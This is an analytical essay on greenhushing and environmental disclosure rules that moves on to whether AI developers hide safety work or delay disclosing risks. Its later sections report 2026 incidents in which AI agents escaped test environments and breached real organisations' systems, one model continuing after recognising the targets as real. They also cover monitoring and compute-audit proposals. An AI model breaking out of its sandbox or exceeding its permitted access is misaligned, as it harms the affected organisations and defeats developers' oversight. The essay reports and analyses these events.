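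The Pathways Alliance, a group of six large oil-sands producers, removed almost everything from its website and social media as the amendments became law. It blamed uncertainty about the new rules and said it still believed its statements were true. The competition authority was already investigating the group's advertising after a complaint from Greenpeace.

The alliance's deletions are often given as an example of greenhushing, but much of what it deleted was promises about a plan to reach net zero by 2050, which included a carbon capture project its members had not yet committed to build. The producers had cut their emissions per barrel, which was a real achievement, but the industry's total emissions had grown with its output. So the deletions probably removed some true good news along with claims that would have been hard to defend. They show that the law reduced the number of claims,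 but not that most of the lost claims were honest.

The law can also give companies a reason to withhold information that might be unflattering. In 2025 Royal Bank of Canada cited the amended Act when it declined to publish the ratio of its low-carbon energy financing to its fossil fuel financing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the ratio would have made the bank look good or bad.

Canada's competition authority issued final guidelines in June 2025, and later that month private parties gained the right to ask a tribunal for permission to bring their own cases. In its November 2025 budget, the government said the provisions were creating uncertainty for investors and leading some parties to slow their environmental work. As introduced that month, Bill C-15 kept the duty to support a claim but dropped the reference to an internationally recognised methodology and the private route for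 greenwashing cases. These changes would lower the risk for an honest company that has good evidence but can't be sure which method a tribunal would accept, though fewer people could then challenge a dishonest one.

The European Union chose more specific rules. Its directive on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition has applied since 27 September 2026 and bans several kinds of claim made to consumers:

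- general words such as "green" or "sustainable", unless the firm can show recognised excellent environmental performance
- claims that a product has a neutral or reduced climate impact because the firm bought carbon credits
- sustainability labels that neither a public authority nor an independently checked certification scheme stands behind
- promises about future performance without a detailed public plan that an independent expert checks regularly.

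A firm with good records can still publicise its environmental performance. The directive bans "climate-friendly packaging" as a generic claim if the firm has nothing more to support it, but allows the specific claim that all the energy used to make the packaging was renewable, if that is true. It should therefore reduce vague exaggeration more than it silences companies like Danone, which replaced a broad claim with a measurable one. A small guesthouse that has cut its energy use but never measured it will find it harder to make a permitted claim. Many of the hotel marketers Khan and colleagues interviewed relied on certificates to communicate their environmental work, and they will be able to continue only if the certification scheme meets the new standard.

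In Sweden, communications professionals expect companies to say less. Lina Gustavsson, a communications strategist, told the trade magazine Miljö & Utveckling, in *Dilemmat med Empco*, that there was enormous confusion about the directive and companies might choose not to communicate at all. The legislation has added to the confusion, because most of the rules take effect through Sweden's existing marketing law, but a government inquiry proposed that the remaining changes not take effect until January 2027. Gustavsson chairs a Swedish prize, the Greenhushpriset, for organisations that have made progress on climate but been too cautious about saying so. Communications agencies earn money from green advertising, so they have reason to dislike rules that discourage it.

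Mattias Goldmann, a member of the prize jury, supports the purpose of the rules but has a stronger objection, that they put the whole burden of proof on those trying to make a difference. A company that sells petrol and makes no environmental claims has nothing to prove under these rules, or under any other law that applies only to claims.

Studies of investors don't suggest that they expect such laws to do great harm. The EU also proposed a Green Claims Directive in 2023, which would have required firms to have environmental claims independently verified before using them, but negotiations stalled in June 2025. *From Symbolic to Substantive* (2026) examined the share prices of 1,524 listed EU companies around the announcement of the proposal and found no significant reaction on average. Investors responded more favourably to companies with larger "environmental legitimacy deficits", meaning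 those whose environmental standing fell further short of expectations. One possible explanation is that these companies had the most to gain from verification because people didn't believe their claims.

### Compulsory reporting

A firm that must report can no longer choose to say nothing, which removes the top row of the table. If it faces both accuracy checks and a charge of hypocrisy, its best remaining choice is to tell the truth, which costs it $60,000 instead of $160,000 or more. Without accuracy checks, exaggeration would be cheapest, at $10,000. Compulsory reporting therefore discourages both overstatement and understatement only if someone checks the figures.

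Mandatory disclosure may also make the charge of hypocrisy less damaging. Mirko Heinle, an accounting professor, told Knowledge at Wharton in 2022 that companies partly fear standing out. A company is less likely to stand out, for better or worse, when its competitors all have to disclose the same things. Critics also can't easily accuse a firm of boasting when the law required the disclosure.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive is the most ambitious reporting law, but amendments adopted in early 2026 greatly narrowed it. It would originally have covered about 50,000 companies, and is now limited to those with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million. The largest listed companies began reporting with their 2024 accounts, and most of the others still covered will start with their 2027 accounts. Reports need independent assurance, though only at the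 "limited" level, which involves less checking than a financial audit.

Companies covered by the directive have to publish bad news as well as good, which makes selective disclosure harder. But they still decide which topics are material (important enough to report), and they can keep their achievements out of their advertising, so a shopper who never reads a sustainability report will know no more than before. Reporting is voluntary again for the thousands of companies the EU has exempted, so a mid-sized firm with an excellent record can go back to saying nothing about it.

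California has laws of both types. Its Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act applies to companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state. The Air Resources Board set 10 August 2026 as the first deadline for reporting their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy. Reporting of emissions from suppliers and customers begins in 2027. The board said it would accept the data companies were already collecting for the first year, so the earliest reports may not be very comparable. A second law requires companies with revenue above $500 million to report how climate change threatens their finances, but a federal appeals court blocked its enforcement in November 2025 while it considered a challenge. Even if enforced, that law would do less to reveal hidden achievements because it concerns risks to the company.

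Another California law, AB 1305, applies only to companies that make certain claims, such as being carbon neutral or having significantly cut their emissions. They have to explain on their websites how they know the claim is true. This discourages unsupported claims, but a company can avoid the work by making no claim. Heinle noticed a similar weakness in a 2022 SEC proposal, which let a company without a target for its suppliers' emissions avoid reporting them and so gave companies a reason not to set a target. The emissions law has neither weakness, because it applies to every company above the revenue threshold.

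If a company's reported emissions fall by 10,000 tonnes, it may have improved its factories, sold one or lost customers. Readers need figures for output and for plants bought and sold before they can credit the company with an achievement. Compulsory emissions figures would still help researchers, who have mostly lacked a record of performance that doesn't depend on a firm's willingness to publicise it.

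Compulsory reporting also exposes companies that stay quiet to protect their environmental work. A firm that reports in California can't keep the same figures from officials in Texas. If it needs those officials' business, it may cut back work that it would otherwise have continued quietly.

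## Whether AI developers understate their safety work

An AI developer understates its safety work if it deliberately tells the public about less than it has done. The work can be research, testing, safeguards, staffing or a delayed release. No published study seems to have measured the gap between what developers do for safety and what they report. Kim and Lyon could measure a similar gap among utilities because they had certified fuel records, but almost everything the public knows about AI safety work comes from the developers. The available evidence is indirect and consists of remarks by current and former employees, company documents and disclosure scores. Most of it concerns OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

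### What employees say

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, gave the account that most resembles understatement. In July 2025 he wrote that safety was "more of a thing" at the company than readers of its critics might guess, and that "most of the work which is done isn't published". If he is right, OpenAI did more safety work than outsiders realized. But he did not say that anyone had decided to keep it quiet. Much of the work he saw dealt with practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm, and engineers who fix such problems may not think the results are worth a paper.

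*On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes French-Owen and collects other accounts, which conflict. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity). Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said he had met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to that risk. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers said that their company leaned towards publishing but did not publish everything. The post states with confidence that the leading labs keep some safety research to themselves, but explains why much more tentatively.

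The author uses "safety hoarding" to mean a lab withholding such research for commercial gain, and suggests several motives for it. Withholding research for most of these reasons would not make the lab look less careful than it is.

| What the lab withholds | Possible motive | How the lab looks |
|---|---|---|
| A safety technique it uses | To keep an advantage over rivals | About as careful as it is, if it advertises the result |
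| A finished safety technique | To publish when the public cares more about safety | Less careful than it is, for now |
| A technique it finds too expensive to use | To avoid criticism for not using it | More careful than it is |
| A problem it has not solved | To avoid bad publicity | Safer than it is |

Only the second row describes understatement, and the post offers it as a theory. The first row resembles Levi Strauss's reported secrecy about its water-saving technique. The post also cites a study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people in the self-driving car industry about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private property that gave their companies a competitive edge. A company can keep its crash data secret and still advertise its cars as safe, so the secrecy harms other companies' passengers without making the company seem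 careless.

### Innocent reasons for silence

Some safety work is dangerous to describe. If testers find a way past a model's safeguards, a full account of how they did it would help criminals do the same. Research into what happens inside a model may also help other developers build a more capable one. Some researchers worry that AI systems trained on descriptions of AI misbehaviour will learn to misbehave.

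Other reasons are more mundane. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a safety team may prefer to spend on the next model. Securities law can also require a company to stay quiet. When a *Los Angeles Times* columnist asked Anthropic about the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company declined to comment and cited the quiet-period rules for companies about to sell shares.

Innocent and commercial reasons for withholding information often coincide. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating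 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked giving others a roadmap for going faster.

The missing evidence was about the speed of research rather than safety work, but both reasons would also apply to a safety technique that made models more capable. An outsider could not tell which reason had mattered more. METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. When a developer never mentions a safety project, outsiders do not know that anything is missing.

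### Investors and Anthropic's prospectus

Safety work uses staff and computing power that could go into new products, and delaying a release postpones revenue. So developers could have the motive Ullmann suggested, to hide the cost from shareholders. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is the best chance so far to look for evidence of this motive.

Wang and Soni (2026) described a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in the Reuters article *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and their returns unclear, and did not disclose what they cost. It also told investors that new models drive its revenue. A month later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed the public version in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He concluded that Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company and was "downplaying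 their willingness to pay real costs for safety". That would be understatement, if he is right about what Anthropic is willing to pay. He also thought that the company was playing down the danger of its technology, which would make the technology look safer than it is.

The missing figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic had just published a related one. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September, reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety work. Of the computing power used by AI agents doing this research and development, the share was about 12 per cent. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists examples of this safety work, including evaluations and alignment, which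 is research on making AI systems act as people intend.

Anthropic called these estimates conservative, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes, and pointed out that some safety research relies more on people than on computers. A low estimate is not brownwashing if the company says it is low, since readers can allow for that. The press can still make the number look smaller. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that the 6 to 12 per cent went to "safety monitoring", which is only a small part of what Anthropic had counted.

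A company might also leave such a number out of a prospectus because readers would disagree about it. An investor may think 6 per cent is a lot to spend on something with unclear returns, while a safety campaigner may think it is shockingly little. Bond and Zeng's model predicts silence when a firm dislikes risk and does not know which of these readers will matter more. But Anthropic published the number where both could find it.

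### What the listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita said that if the company's safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a social mission. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* described a hypothetical in which OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot and analysts call Anthropic slow and too safe.

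These are predictions, and ordinary shareholders have less power at Anthropic than at most listed companies. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on normal matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of the seven directors, although the founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve it. Employees may be the most important shareholders. They hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, so the people who decide whether to delay a release would lose money if the delay lowered the share price.

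Anthropic's first day of trading gave no sign that talk of danger repels investors. The company priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its prospectus had devoted more pages to risks than to the business. But revenue in the first half of the year had risen from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion, and such growth could outweigh almost any worry about the cost of safety. An event study of a single safety announcement would be more informative, but it requires a public share price, which Anthropic has only just acquired.

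Investors may also want safety work for selfish reasons. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said the immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. If an AI agent breaks into a customer's systems, the customer could end its contract, so shareholders have a reason to pay for preventing it. Voluntary carbon cuts in the early 2000s, by contrast, did little to protect a company's sales.

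### Customers who want fewer refusals

Users might expect a safer model to be less useful, as some shoppers expect a green detergent to clean badly. They encounter some safeguards as refusals, such as when a model declines to help a security researcher with an attack. A developer that feared users would think its model less useful would say little about its safeguards.

An AI developer can't hide a model's restrictions for long, because users discover a refusal as soon as they get one. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it announced that extra safeguards restricted some cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. Anthropic might as well explain the restriction, and doing so also shows customers how powerful the model is. Shoppers can't see a detergent's formula, so its maker has more choice about whether to mention it.

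Business customers may prefer the safer model anyway. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said companies want models that are easy to control and understand. He has an interest in saying so, and no study like those on wine shows what buyers pay for a safer model. If both business and individual customers matter to developers, we would expect them to stress safety when selling to banks and usefulness when selling to individuals, but nobody seems to have tested this.

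### Political hostility

American officials began to avoid the word "safety" in 2025. In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. In June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026, President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax".

A developer that depends on federal goodwill could relabel its safety team "security" or "reliability", much as one company replaced "climate" with "energy efficiency" in its job titles. There is little evidence on whether developers have done this. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed how leading companies write about safety in public documents and found that they use the concept to establish their authority and legitimacy. Companies that benefit from the word in this way have a reason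 to keep it. To detect a political effect, researchers would have to compare the same companies' documents from before and after 2025, and check whether the work described by any dropped terms had continued.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that AI developers can face political penalties over safety. The company resisted letting the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, negotiations broke down in February 2026, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon and Amodei's own reputation among the risks Anthropic described to investors. But the dispute was about the terms of use Anthropic wanted, which the Pentagon would have known about even if the company had never mentioned them in public. Anthropic could have avoided the penalty by giving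 way. Staying quiet would only help a developer avoid penalties for safety work that officials can't see, such as internal testing.

### Weakened promises

Developers have given critics many reasons to accuse them of hypocrisy. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had eased its safety restrictions to avoid slowing down. The company had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a wider retreat that also included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, compares what companies say with what they do. For example, it contrasts Amodei's warnings of large-scale destruction with Anthropic's lobbying against the enforcement of safety standards in California.

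Carlos and Lewis found companies going quiet in this situation. A developer that has just weakened a promise might publish less about its testing, because any claim about safety would remind readers of the promise. Only the reduced publishing would count as understatement, since dropping the promise is an actual retreat.

Anthropic talked more about safety in 2026, although critics could attack it on that subject. From July, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents had broken out of test environments, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In September Anthropic published its figures on computing power and on how it monitors its agents, and said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company. One company's behavior over a few months does not refute the hypocrisy explanation, and other developers may have behaved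 differently. A fairer test would follow many developers and record whether each stopped mentioning particular safety projects after an incident and resumed later, as AMD did with its sustainability index.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

Two indices grade what AI developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of one of them, scores companies on 100 indicators, including some on the data and labour used to build a model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies disclosed less about the same things.

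For the index's 2023 edition, the researchers collected public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did so, disclosing information that they had not published before. Evidently the companies had been publishing less than they knew. However, the index covers far more than safety, and some of the new information may have been unflattering or dull. The companies also may not have meant to hide it, since they disclosed it when asked.

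The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer to the subject. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on safety. None of the nine companies in the summer 2026 edition scored above a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and an F each for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

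The AI Safety Index's reviewers rely on public information and on what the companies tell them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Only five of the eight companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition, Fortune (2025) reported.

| Developer | Practices it follows | Practices it claims to follow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 | 8 |
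| B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 8, half of them falsely | 8 |

Three companies could get the same grade even if one understates its safety work, one describes it accurately and one exaggerates it. We therefore can't tell from xAI's F whether the company has done little safety work or just disclosed little of it. A higher grade also doesn't mean that a company has told the public everything.

Reading the underlying documents does not fully solve the problem. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe tests for dangerous capabilities. The companies often do not explain why strong results, for example on biological weapons, still mean that a model is safe. They may have a careful argument that they chose not to publish, or they may have no good argument. (Developers sometimes also publish a system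 card, the report that accompanies a new model, late.)

### How loudly developers talk about safety

People who follow the AI industry usually accuse developers of overstating their safety work. *Beware safety-washing* uses "safety-washing" to mean misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a company's priority, when it is not. The term is modelled on greenwashing, and there is no equally familiar word for hiding AI safety work.

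Anthropic in particular often advertises safety. Its prospectus uses the capitalised term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of AI for humanity's benefit, 42 times, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). On the day of the listing, when a company afraid of shareholders might have avoided the topic, Amodei told the audience that "an obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying that staff would have to spend more effort on "double- and triple-checking" that its systems are safe.

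Amodei's essay of September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further by calling on the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said that more caution is needed. Their statements are good evidence that neither man is afraid to be associated with safety, but they show little about how much safety work their companies do, because an executive can call for an industry-wide slowdown without slowing down his own company. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay, and thezvi reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

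Anthropic is also an unusual company to generalise from. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not developing AI safely, and Amodei writes that he wants safety to be "something on which AI companies compete". A company with that strategy loses customers, recruits and political influence if it hides its safety work. A developer that sells itself on speed or freedom from restrictions has less to gain from publicising its safety work and might keep quiet about a competent safety team. The hypothesis is more plausible for such companies, but outsiders also know the least about them.

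### How an audit could measure the gap

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose records similar to the utilities' fuel records. Each company would log the hours and purpose of every job it runs on its chips, and auditors would check the logs before the company published how it divides its computing power. In their example, research to make models more capable normally uses 66 per cent of a company's computing power, but 20 per cent during an agreed slowdown.

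With such logs, researchers could apply Kim and Lyon's measure to safety. If a developer reported that 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety and the auditors found 8 per cent, X would be (6 − 8)/6, or −0.33, and the developer would have understated its safety work. If the auditors found 4 per cent, X would be 0.33, which would indicate overstatement.

Dean and Larsen designed their system to verify a slowdown, so they worry most about companies that disguise capabilities research as something else. A company might overstate its safety efforts by calling such research safety work. They think that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat, which would be accurate enough to distinguish 66 per cent from 20. But if they mean six percentage points, the error could hide a safety share as small as the one Anthropic reported. The logs would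 also miss work that needs few chips, such as a month that a researcher spends reading a model's answers or a meeting where a company decides to postpone a release.

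## Whether AI developers withhold findings about risk

A developer that keeps quiet about an alarming test result is practising selective disclosure, because the omission makes it look better, whereas keeping quiet about its safety work makes it look worse.

An AI developer may withhold good and bad safety findings for the same reason. A company that checks every paper for commercial secrets, for example, may hold back both a new safeguard and an alarming test result. An outsider who knows only that the company publishes less can't tell whether the public now overestimates or underestimates its safety.

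Unravelling is unlikely to make developers disclose bad findings, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run. A developer that reports nothing may have found a problem, found none or never looked.

### From the test to the public

Several decisions determine whether the public hears of a finding. The team that runs a test must first recognise that the result matters. Managers then decide whether to pursue it or treat it as a glitch. If the researchers write a paper, the company's reviewers can approve it, change it or stop it. The staff who write the system card decide whether to include the result. If a model has caused trouble outside the company, somebody must also decide whether to tell the victims, the authorities and the public.

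A developer can withhold many alarming findings even if no single reviewer blocks many of them. Suppose it has 50 reassuring findings and 50 alarming ones, and each must pass four reviews. If reviewers at each stage approve 95 per cent of the reassuring findings and 80 per cent of the alarming ones, about 41 reassuring findings and 20 alarming ones reach the public. The alarming share falls from a half to a third, although every reviewer could truthfully say they approve most alarming findings.

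Some problems go unreported because testing never finds them. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. Testers will probably find fewer problems in nine days than in 90, but OpenAI could still report everything they found in the system card. A short test counts as selective disclosure only if the company kept it short to avoid bad results, which would be very hard to prove.

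### Limits on publication

Complaints about internal review predate ChatGPT. Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics (*Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, 2020). In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light. One paper was about content recommendation systems, such as YouTube's, and a manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

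Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said another disputed paper dwelt on possible harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. That can be a fair criticism, since full disclosure includes good news as well as bad. We would need to know whether Google's reviewers also sent back papers that discussed only benefits to judge whether the company applied this standard fairly.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, partly through a six-month embargo on some papers. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals before they could publish. The *Financial Times*’s sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

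They described several kinds of paper that DeepMind held back, and most were not risk findings. Some papers would have helped competitors, which makes them trade secrets. Others showed that Google's Gemini model performed worse than a rival's, which is embarrassing but doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini is more dangerous. Sherwood News reported in *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* that the company also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily reported in *Gemini Above All* that DeepMind sometimes blocked papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile.

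A vulnerability is a risk finding, but in this case silence made OpenAI look better, not Google. It also left OpenAI's users less informed, unless DeepMind warned OpenAI privately. A person close to DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind does not block papers on security vulnerabilities, and publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaw.

DeepMind replied that it still shares a great deal of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a later interview in which Hassabis, the company's chief executive, said that an industry-wide pullback in open research was one of the things limiting how fast AI could advance. It is well established that DeepMind tightened its policy, but the reports contain little evidence that it used the change to hide dangers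 in its own models.

The allegation against OpenAI is closer to withholding bad news. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish economic research on the harm AI might do, such as replacing jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI that September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague had also left.

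OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it releases AI as well as studying it, it must "take agency for the outcomes". That could mean solving problems before publicising them, and a company could use this reasoning to justify delaying almost any unwelcome result.

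Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that OpenAI's chief economist reported to Chris Lehane, the global affairs executive and a specialist in damage control. The economist's team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. This reporting line creates an obvious temptation to withhold unfavorable findings, but neither Gizmodo nor eWeek identifies a finished study that OpenAI refused to release. If researchers stopped proposing unwelcome projects, no such study would exist. Job losses are also a different kind of harm from those caused by a misbehaving model, so the case is better evidence of how OpenAI treats bad news than of hidden safety results.

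Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving in October 2024. He wrote that the company had become so prominent that it was hard for him to publish on everything he thought important. He also wrote that some constraints were reasonable and that he had helped draft OpenAI's own. His account suggests that a company under close scrutiny may review each paper from so many angles that it publishes little, even if nobody intends to conceal anything.

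### Late system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later. Google had told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental, although the public could already use the model. When the card came out in mid-April, an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to a Fortune headline. Fortune reported that British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay because the company had signed international commitments to be open about safety.

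OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. It published none for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and said the model was not at the frontier and did not need one. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

A late model card does not show that a developer had something to hide. The card contains good news as well as bad, so the delay also postpones credit for the safety work, and staff may just have been slow to write it. But Google said it had finished certain tests before release, so those results existed while people were deciding whether to use the model, and Google chose to release the model before it was ready to publish them. Releasing a model before finishing its tests is a more serious fault, but a developer that does so is not yet withholding a result.

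### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations during tests and training. These cases are more informative than the disputes over papers because the dates show how long each company knew before it told anyone.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, said incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were part of a single issue. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard, says Irregular notified all the developers involved in late July. The dates for Anthropic in the table come partly from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

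| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By late July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July for the attack, later in July for OpenAI's part | Hugging Face for the attack, OpenAI for its own part |
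| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics | 18 June | August | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
| Google: three companies | May | By late July | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |

A developer may disclose an incident late because it did not notice it, or because it noticed and kept quiet. The Medicare case involved both. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the breach occurred on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. At least 44 of those days, more than half, passed before OpenAI knew, and it then took at most 40 days to notify the government.

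Late disclosure is a decision, unlike late discovery, which is a failure of monitoring. OpenAI attributed its delay in disclosing to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The McDonald's executive who coined "greenmuting" listed waiting for complete certainty among the bad reasons for silence about good works. It is a worse reason when somebody else's system may still be open to attack. In October, Kwon told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

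The way OpenAI gave notice also caused delay. It wrote to a generic address that staff checked once a day, according to The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, passed the matter to the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters about it in New York later that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The government therefore also kept the news from the public for about two weeks, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says that emails and texts reveal delays in Canberra.

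Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not written to Services Australia. OpenAI would not have sent the email if it had been determined to conceal the breach, but it might have chosen the same address if it wanted little attention. Kwon said staff chose that address because they had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for a technical contact.

OpenAI has since started to monitor models in real time during training. It told the government of New South Wales about a later intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Better monitoring helped OpenAI discover the intrusion sooner, and public anger in Australia gave it a strong reason to report it promptly.

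### Four developers and the same vendor

The Irregular cases allow a better comparison between companies. The vendor says it told all four developers at about the same time, so different discovery dates can't explain why they went public at different times. Anthropic went public on 30 July and Meta in August. *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its case only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it.

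The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google made sure the three affected companies knew, and that a spokesperson said it had notified authorities. The companies could therefore protect themselves, but customers, researchers and voters, who might have drawn conclusions about Google's models, learned of the matter about seven weeks after Google did.

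Google defended itself by saying that Gemini had stopped by itself in all three cases. The company saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If so, the episode was partly good news, and Google withheld evidence that its training worked. But if Google had expected the public to see it that way, it would have had little reason to keep quiet. An announcement would also have revealed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems before it stopped. Google may have wanted to protect those companies' privacy, although Anthropic disclosed its incidents without identifying the organisations.

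Anthropic disclosed much sooner than Google did, although its story was more damaging because its model continued after identifying the companies it was dealing with as real. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, after one of its researchers had resigned over safety. This sequence doesn't show that the resignation prompted the disclosure.

The separate announcements were also misleading about the cause. Anyone reading them as they came out could reasonably have thought that four developers had failed independently. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that four developers losing control of four models would raise concerns about what models can do, whereas one badly configured test is a problem of managing a supplier. Disclosing the common cause earlier would have made the industry look less alarming on this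 point, though each developer may not have known how many others Irregular had contacted.

### Bad news that developers published

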